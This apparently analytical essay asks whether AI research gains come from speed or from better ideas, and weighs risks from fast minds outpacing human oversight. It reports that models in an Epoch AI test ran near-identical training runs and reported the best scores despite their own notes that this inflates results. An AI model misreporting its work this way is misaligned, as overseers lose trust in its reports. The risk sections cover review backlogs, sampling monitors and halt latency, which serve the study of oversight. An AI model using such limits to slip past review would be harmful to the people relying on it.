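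In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that extra researchers can remove the delays that experiments cause. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes by adding more of today's engineers, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. Training runs likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to explosive progress, though perhaps later than standard models imply.

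So far, the effects inside AI companies look more like the k = 5 column. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments still need compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026. It also says that OpenAI's compute had grown significantly, and that compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks disappear.

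The newest evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative, so much of the support for these findings is not public. The maximum is also hard to infer from a doubling, because the formula gives roughly a doubling at k = 5 whatever the value of ρ.

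Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. Once he counts the added compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

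Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips only if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though they think it has been rising. They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model. Progress could then come in spurts, fast until the easily tested improvements ran out and slower afterwards.

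## What AI's research results from 2024 to 2026 show about speed

AI systems have now done enough research to test some of these arguments. A machine may get a result before people do because it thinks faster, makes more attempts, or has better ideas, and the result can look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how the machine did the work, how many attempts failed, how much people helped, and how much thought people had already given the problem.

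### Ten times as many attempts

Wijk and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks in *RE-Bench* (2024), an early study of this kind. Agents are AI systems that can use a computer and work through a task on their own. They wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

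Even with eight hours, the agents didn't quite match experts who had the same time. If the agents had been experts running at ten times normal speed, they would have done 20 hours of expert work in two and easily beaten people who had eight. A typical attempt by an agent must therefore have been worth much less than an expert's. The agents' early lead was probably also partly due to the experts' slow start, since a person may spend much of the first two hours reading the code.

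Each expert had eight hours to work on a task, and the 32-hour score is what the best of four such attempts would achieve. Working longer raised the experts' scores between two and eight hours. The further gain at 32 hours came from having more people try. The agents also had several attempts but gained less from them, perhaps because they tended to make the same mistakes each time.

One agent beat every expert at writing a small, fast program for an AI chip. A computer can time such a program almost instantly, so many quick attempts should help most on this kind of task.

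### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Testing a research idea usually takes much longer than generating one. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language research. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, so running the model five times as long would probably have added few new ones. The ideas were then ranked automatically, and experts judged the top AI ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas.

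In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Other experts reviewed the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, changed between the proposal and the finished project.

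| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, and the human ideas' from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference between them is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in the AI ideas' scores is clear on all four measures. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how an experiment will turn out, and they apparently overestimated the AI ideas.

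Getting ideas five times faster would not have helped these researchers much, because they would still have needed 100 hours to test each one.

Both experiments used models from 2024. Two years later, AI's results have changed greatly in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof, but much less in some other kinds of research.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The recent annual rate is therefore 16 times the old record and at least 68 times the old average.

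This is plainly a gap in practice. But it is a count of a whole field's results per year, so it measures throughput, which an AI company can raise by running thousands of copies of a model at once. The individual results are more informative about why the rate rose.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can always undo it. By July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample that can be written in only 216 characters, a map in three variables that passes the test but can't be undone by any polynomial map.

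Suppose a program had looked for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by trying every string made from 20 symbols. There are about 10^281 strings of the counterexample's length. By the formula for search depth, a program five times as fast could search strings about half a character longer in the same time, and a program a million times as fast could search strings fewer than five characters longer. A sensible search would skip nearly all of these strings, but its success would then depend mostly on choosing what to skip. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

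Anyone who had thought of the map in 1939 could have checked it with a pencil. People lacked the idea but could understand it as soon as they saw it, so the example shows no gap in principle.

A quick search would be even less able to settle the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 he conjectured that this number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n above 1, such as n^1.01. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A computer could test arrangements of points forever without refuting the conjecture, because no single arrangement shows how fast the number grows. The model had to find a way to construct larger and larger arrangements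 and prove that the number of pairs in them grows faster than Erdős conjectured.

Both of these results are counterexamples, where a fast searcher has an obvious advantage because one object is enough to settle the question. But djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

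Tao once described AI's contribution as "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems." That fits an explanation based on the number of attempts, since AI can spend an hour on every neglected problem and solve the few that were never very hard. The explanation fits the most-discussed problems much less well, because many people had already tried those.

### How much thinking the machines did

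When a machine solves a problem with much less thinking than people have already spent on it without success, something other than speed must have helped. A machine that was only faster would need about as much subjective time as people do, though it would finish in fewer days.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model received about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI describes 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result used about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly translate into 1 to 20 million tokens. According to OpenAI, almost every result came from a single agent with a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

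A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person could speak in two working weeks. Speaking 20 million tokens would take about ten months. Even if the failed attempts used as many tokens as the successful ones, all 4,000 problems would take between 170 and 3,300 working years to speak. The world has tens of thousands of research mathematicians, so they probably do more work than that every year.

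Since words are a poor measure of thought, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, it makes it unlikely that the model succeeded mainly by thinking for longer than people had. On problems that specialists had worked on for years, the model more likely made better guesses or knew more of the relevant mathematics.

Mathematicians who read the papers mostly thought so too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in them and expects that people who understood the ideas could use them in many new ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. The model had used it in two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The number theorist Jared Lichtman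 considered GPT-5.4 Pro's answer to one of Erdős's problems worthy of "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

Sauer's example also suggests where some of these ideas came from. His trick was already in print, and the new step was to see where else it would work. A model has read far more papers than any mathematician, and each one gives it another technique to try. A person who read five times as fast could learn more techniques, but hardly all of them in a lifetime. The model's advantage in reading speed has improved the quality of its guesses.

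### From 41.6% to a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function (points where the function equals zero) lie on one line. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread out as evenly as possible. AI systems worked on the hypothesis three times in 2026, and the record of each effort is somewhat different.

In August, Anthropic described how a staff member who is not a mathematician had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. The staff member mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's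 nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

A 1989 proof put that figure just under 41%, and more than 30 years of refinements added less than one point. Making those refinements five times faster would have added only a few more points. Claude got further by combining several recent papers with one from 2000, which nobody had tried. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens in total, equivalent to about 15 months of full-time speech, which is much less time than specialists had spent on the problem.

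The 650 ideas from the first session failed. The second session worked when the copies went much deeper and built on one another's results, which looks more like the long chains and communicating teams of the earlier experiments than like a thousand separate guesses. But the second session may also have benefited from what went wrong in the first, so the comparison isn't clean.

Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the Fields medallist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the real problem. Even a result of 100% would have left room for rare exceptions, so raising the percentage could not have proved the hypothesis.

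OpenAI's October papers included a different advance, a proof that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. Previously, mathematicians had been able to rule out zeros only in a thin region whose width shrinks towards zero. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the proof probably took far more than three hours of computing.

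Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found together with Claude. Since his student days he had planned to attempt the problem decades later, and he had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. By his own account, he chose the approach. He had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards the version of the real problem that most resembled it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He singles out one step, in which Claude suggested taking a sum over the numbers up to X and applying a certain transformation about √X times in a row. He expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

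Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months, but apparently nobody has published how long this proof took or how much computing it used. Without those figures, we can't tell how much of the achievement was due to speed. From the story, Alpöge seems to have supplied the direction, and Claude the speed and some surprising ideas, and the proof seems to have needed all three.

The form of the proof can give the wrong impression that it is an example of what only a fast mind can do. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it filled 17 million lines. That is likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). At 100 lines per working day, one person would need 680 years to write that much, so no human could have done it.

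But a version from five days later had 76,000 lines, which the same person could write in three years. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein independently checked both versions by computer. The proof was so long mostly because of how Claude had written it down, and speed made it possible to publish it before anyone had tidied it up.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central step to 13 simpler claims but doesn't yet prove them in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge expects large simplifications soon. So far, people seem to be following the proof in the "extreme slow motion" in which Aaronson expected them to follow much faster minds, taking weeks or months to study what took the machine much less time, but nothing about the proof suggests that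 they will never understand it.

### Work that needed no new idea

Some of the year's results are much closer to examples of pure speed. In September, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had found the proof in the 1990s, so Claude only had to fill in the details, which people had expected to take years. Even if "years" means only two, Claude was about 66 times faster. The work was within human ability, since a team of people had a plan for it and enough patience to carry it out.

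In the same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. One agent working alone would have needed about two years and three months. A database is easy to divide, so many agents working at ordinary speed can do the work of one fast agent here.

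Credit for the discovery is disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

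If Rodríguez Mestre is right, people had already made the finding at their own pace, and the agents at most made it faster. If people also told the agents where to look, the 21 hours don't include all the thinking behind it. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory work that even 950 agents can't do in an afternoon.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, lies somewhere in between. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's agents reached a solution in 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses how much it depended on earlier human research. If people had already worked out most of the approach, the agents' speed explains more of this result than of the Jacobian counterexample. Two months later,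 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger solution.

### Agents that stopped with time to spare

AI research itself gives the clearest cases in which extra speed would have made no difference. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing, and six days. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

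Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for model use spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after quick tests on poor data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Many of the faults that the human reviewers found had already appeared in the agents' own automatic reviews, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats.

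An agent that quits after three days of a six-day project will quit after about 14 hours if it runs five times faster (k = 5). The agents needed better judgement about which ideas deserved more time. The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew a machine had written them, and better instructions might have kept the agents going. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or were only unable to change course.

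In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI report a similar test with a clearer target. They asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model, gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training slower, and some of its improvement came from features outside the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

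Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, although their own notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Suppose a worthless method's score varies slightly by chance from run to run. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. A faster machine could do a hundred runs and report a score about 2.5 standard deviations above it, even though the method was no better.

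GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in training, scored highest among the models but did not match that method. The newer model had the right idea but failed to carry it out fully, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

This is surprisingly close to what Si and colleagues found with much weaker models. Newer research from METR shows the same unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an update in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long people take to do them, had been doubling every four months. At that pace, it would have grown 64-fold in the two years after *RE-Bench*.

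OpenAI's own figures vary just as much by type of work. The company estimated in November that its agents completed without help 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A pure speed-up would not produce this difference.

Length matters less than one might expect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for October and March:

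| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed only through random slips, equally likely in every hour of work, doubling a task's length would square its probability of success. Given October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks, agents would have completed about 21% (0.46²) of the longer ones, but they completed 35%. Some tasks are apparently well within the agents' ability at either length, while others are beyond it, and a second attempt at those is not much use. People may also give agents only the long tasks that suit them, which would also raise the success rate on long tasks.

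Between March and October, the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled. Agents also became much faster over the same period, but a faster agent that chooses a bad approach will usually just fail sooner, so most of the improvement probably came from better models. OpenAI said in September that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### The same results at a fifth of the speed

The table shows how long some of the year's results would have taken if all the work had run more slowly, which is one way to see how much speed mattered.

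| Result | Actual time | Five times slower | A hundred times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical October mathematics result | 3 hours | 15 hours | 12.5 days |
| DNA search | 21 hours | 4.4 days | 12.5 weeks |
| Navier–Stokes solution | 88 hours | 18 days | 1 year |
| Zeta function result, second session | 1.5 days | 7.5 days | 5 months |
| Fermat proof in Lean | 11 days | 55 days | 3 years |

All of these results would still have arrived in 2026 or early 2027 if the AI systems had worked at a fifth of the speed. Even at a hundredth of the speed, none would have taken much more than three years, and some of the problems had been open for decades. A fivefold speed-up therefore did not make the results possible, though it would have decided who came first in a close race. It would also have decided the two-hour contests in *RE-Bench*, because the slower side had no time to catch up.

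The Fermat translation and the DNA search fit the view that speed makes only a difference of degree, since people already knew how to do the work and the machines did it sooner. The jump in solved mathematics problems looks more like a threshold, because in about a year AI went from solving almost none of the famous ones to solving dozens. But the jump seems to have come mainly from better guesses. A 2024 model running five times faster would not have found the Jacobian counterexample, and there is no good reason to think that one running a thousand times faster would have.

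That conclusion has one large gap. Models got better at mathematics and programming partly by practising on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. A model that ran at a fifth of the speed on the same chips would have practised a fifth as much in the same number of months, and might have made much worse guesses as a result. Some of the apparent quality of a model's guesses may therefore come from its speed during training.

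This would also explain why AI improved most at proofs and programs, which give quick feedback, and less at research ideas, which may take 100 hours of work to test.

For the Riemann hypothesis and most of the October results, the evidence can't separate these causes, because the models became faster and more capable at the same time and the companies also gave them more computing power. OpenAI could help separate them by running the same model on its list of 4,000 problems again, with 36 minutes of computing for each instead of three hours. If the model solved nearly as many, five times the speed makes little difference on such problems. The company could also give an older model a hundred times as many tokens as the new one used. If the older model then solved a large share of the 372, more thinking would have been enough. Nobody appears to have published either test.

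## What a speed gap alone would mean for catastrophic risk

It is hard to separate better guesses from faster thinking in AI's research record, but the difference may matter less for catastrophic risk, the risk of events that kill vast numbers of people or permanently damage civilisation. People usually have limited time to stop a disaster, so a mind that is only faster than they are might cause one because they would work out what was happening too late.

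The science-fiction writer Greg Egan has a view close to Deutsch's. He expects that people could understand anything another kind of mind worked out, given enough patience and paper. He has also dismissed warnings about runaway AI, but that doesn't follow from his first view. Even if people could understand any idea, a human-level mind on a computer could run much faster than a person. It could also make copies of itself, train each one to the level of the best human specialist in some field, and have them work together closely. None of this requires a new kind of thought, just as the Industrial Revolution greatly increased economic growth and military power without any change in human brains.

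A participant in *What To Do*, an online discussion of environmentalism and AI safety, objects that Egan imagines people who can always get the software they need to keep up with the machines. That software might come too late, and so might the means of speeding up human thinking that Deutsch hopes for.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one taken by people elsewhere. He thinks a competent adviser might call it the most serious threat to national security in a century. These minds are better as well as faster, so the example doesn't isolate speed. But if each were only as good as an experienced professional, together they would still do as much thinking as 500 million professionals. Software also needs no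 sleep, so a single mind with k = 10 could get through 42 forty-hour working weeks in one calendar week. If a government took two weeks to arrange an emergency meeting, that mind would have more than a year and a half of working time to prepare.

Being fast doesn't give a mind a reason to do harm. Amodei says the key question is how likely AI systems are to choose to do harm, and he rejects both the claim that they never would and the claim that their training makes it inevitable. Fast minds could also cause harm without any motive of their own, either by accident or because people use obedient ones as weapons.

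### Events that end before people respond

If a plan needs S hours of thought, a mind with speed-up factor k can finish it in S/k hours. People who need R hours to notice and react are too late whenever

S/k < R

Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 40 hours of thought at ordinary speed, and the staff will notice the break-in ten hours after it starts. An attacker at ordinary speed can't finish in time. One that thinks five times as fast (k = 5) finishes in eight hours, and one with k = 10,000 finishes in about 14 seconds. As with the problems that take between T and kT years, there is a threshold speed for success, and here it depends on how quickly the defenders can act.

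A fast system can be dangerous with very little intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* borrows from control theory the idea that speed, precision and intelligence can partly make up for one another. Its example is a virus, which is "a very stupid thing indeed" but reproduces too fast for many of its opponents. A somewhat cleverer controller can also make up for a lot of lost speed.

Ordinary software has already caused expensive damage by acting faster than people could correct it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the US stock market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program did no planning, and any trader could have understood the error, but the staff didn't find the cause in time.

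A quick way to stop a system therefore helps. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a model running in Ultrafast mode at 750 tokens a second could write about 20,000 words. A mind with k = 5 would get nearly three minutes of thought, and one with k = 10,000 would get four days. Somebody has to notice the problem and give the order first, which will often take much longer than 35 seconds.

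Some decisions get worse when people have to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, the effect is similar to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

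### A lead that grows more valuable

The race calculation showed that a modest speed advantage usually wins a long contest. It can also lead to further advantages if the winner of one round uses the result to do better in the next. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority in only one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

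That example only partly supports them. Smallpox killed a large share of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside the Spanish. A technological lead evidently helped, but it might not have been enough without the disease and the allies.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures for how fast a lead in AI might grow. Human research effort increases by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that once AI systems do as much research as people, their effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, if the trends of early 2025 continue until then. Suppose two identical projects grow at that rate and one is six months ahead. At any moment, the leader has

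√25 = 5

times as much research effort as its rival. That is the throughput of a k = 5 advantage, although most of it would probably come from extra copies and not from faster ones.

The rival stays six months behind, but those six months matter more. The paper's forecast is that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, so six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. In a war, a five-year lead in weapons might be decisive. But this holds only if the 25-fold growth results in actual weapons, and factories and tests would slow that down.

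### More work than people can check

Many precautions depend on a person reading a machine's work before it takes effect. Suppose a reviewer can check work as fast as one ordinary worker can produce it. A machine that works five times as fast as that worker (k = 5) adds four days of unread work every day, so after a working year the reviewer is four years behind. Checking is usually quicker than producing, so the real backlog might be smaller, but the machine's owners could also run a hundred copies, which would increase it.

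Five reviewers could keep up with the one machine if each could judge a separate part. Dividing the work this way is fine for unrelated documents but riskier for a large program, where a change that looks harmless may be dangerous in combination with one that another reviewer has read.

The alternative is to check a sample. A reviewer who reads one change in five has a 20% chance of catching a single harmful one. If there are ten harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A reviewer who can read only one change in 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of catching any of the ten. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated misbehaviour at modest speeds, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible act.

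### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent security emergency in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, shows how a contest can go when both sides have AI. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of a serious memory fault in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team had several possible fixes, all with drawbacks, and needed consensus to choose one, so work stalled and restarted for months.

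On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP. Twelve days later, with some help from AI, a researcher there reported a way to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days later. Had Calif found the flaw five times as fast, it would have saved less than ten of the 83 days between the start of the audit and the fix.

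The defenders used the wait to distribute fixes privately. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the plan was to protect the biggest web hosts before the public heard about the flaws, by then known as PHP2Shell. The secret mostly held, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October. Three days later the flaws' reference numbers leaked, and PHP's developers released the repair the next day, apparently one day earlier than planned.

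Many attacks followed, but very few are known to have succeeded. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one research group's monitoring network had by then recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Another researcher saw 35 attacks succeed, but against decoy servers whose setup made them easier to break into.

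The picture on 26 October was already out of date. Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that the security firm Dream had found an attack from 25 October. A suspected China-linked attacker, apparently with AI assistance, had taken full control of 25 servers, including three in a US government-affiliated environment. The attacker had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls down to 240 targets and compromised roughly one in ten of them.

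This was still far from the disaster many people had feared, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the defence. Whittaker thinks the secrecy prevented many break-ins but also says "We got lucky", because the flaws were difficult to exploit. SC Media UK reports that another security firm, Trail of Bits, had built a reliable attack for ordinary servers and kept it private, which a criminal with the same skill would not have done. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

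The case also shows the pressure on human reviewers. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a member of the small team has to read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. AI helps sort the reports, but it also helps outsiders write them. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP's developers released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which was a gap in the emergency repair.

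### When defenders are fast too

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and in the PHP case the defenders found the flaws first. If both sides were five times faster at everything, their chances would stay the same. But AI usually speeds up only the thinking, so the side that has to wait more gains less.

Suppose attackers need 20 days of thought to turn a flaw into a working attack. Defenders need 5 days of thought to write a repair, and people need 10 calendar days to test and install it. Both sides start on the same day and have the same speed-up.

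| Speed-up for both sides | Attack ready | Repair installed | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 20 days | 15 days | Defenders |
| k = 1.5 | 13.3 days | 13.3 days | Tie |
| k = 5 | 4 days | 11 days | Attackers |
| k = 100 | 5 hours | 10 days | Attackers |

Equal access to AI turns a five-day win for the defenders into a seven-day loss at k = 5. They could still win with a head start of more than a week, and PHP's defenders had 67 days between the first reports and the first known attack attempts. That head start depended on the right people finding the flaw first and keeping quiet about it. An attacker may also have to wait, for example for somebody to build or deliver something, and then the extra speed helps the defenders more.

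Better institutions can shorten the ten days. The PHP team has begun to decide by majority, so one disagreement can't hold up a repair for months. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, notes that an organisation's response speed may depend a lot on its size. A bank may have staff on call all night, while a small business may not know that its website uses PHP.

Some defences don't need quick thinking. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push US share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. People had written the rule for that pause long before the crash. Disconnecting a system is even simpler, though hospitals and power grids can't stay offline for long. Japanese banks went offline during the PHP emergency, probably on purpose, giving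 up some business to gain time.

### How easily speed turns into power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of the whole argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish what AI systems can do from how far people adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change their habits, rules and equipment. Factories took about that long to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI will far outperform people, as it does in chess. In forecasting, for example, they believe skilled people are already close to the highest accuracy that the randomness of events allows.

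Nuclear history gives this view some support. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this lead did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and a war would have brought heavy losses. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, the monopoly would have lasted only about five months.

Amodei accepts that his imaginary country might have to wait for the physical world, and considers its lack of bodies the best counterargument to his fears. He replies that AI systems could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or design robots. He adds that they might not need machines of their own, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The robots would still take months or years to build, and any new technology they relied on would be delayed by experiments. Persuading or paying people is faster,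 but any of them might refuse or tell others.

The argument from slow adoption is strongest where an AI system needs approval before it can be used. A hospital that takes five years to approve a system is safe from that system's mistakes for five years. But attackers don't need an institution's approval, and there was none for the attack on the 25 servers. An attacker needs only one way in, and the same slowness that delays a hospital's use of new software also delays its security repairs. Competition may also weaken the protection that review provides, if companies that let AI act without review get ahead of those that don't.

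Nothing so far shows that a mind with k = 5 could cause a catastrophe by speed alone. People could often respond in time by working in shifts, adding reviewers or preparing automatic limits. At k = 10,000 most of those remedies fail, because nobody can take part in a contest that lasts seconds. People could then prevent an outcome only if it were impossible from the start, or physically slow enough for them to see it coming.

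### What more time would not fix

If speed is the only difference, people can catch up by pausing the machine and studying what it has done until they understand it. They could also run a copy at human speed and question it, or have an equally fast AI of ordinary human ability read everything and report back. That reviewer would have to be trustworthy, and might share the machine's blind spots if both came from the same model, but it would not need any ability that people lack.

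A gap in principle would remove these remedies. Suppose a machine proposes thousands of new settings for a national power grid that together would let it shut down any city it chose, and that seeing this requires a concept no human can form. Engineers could study the plan for ten years and still approve it. Slowing the machine down would only delay the plan, and a million fast reviewers of human ability would also miss the danger. People would have to judge the plan by its results, which is too late if the first result is a disaster, or rely on another mind as capable as the one that made it.

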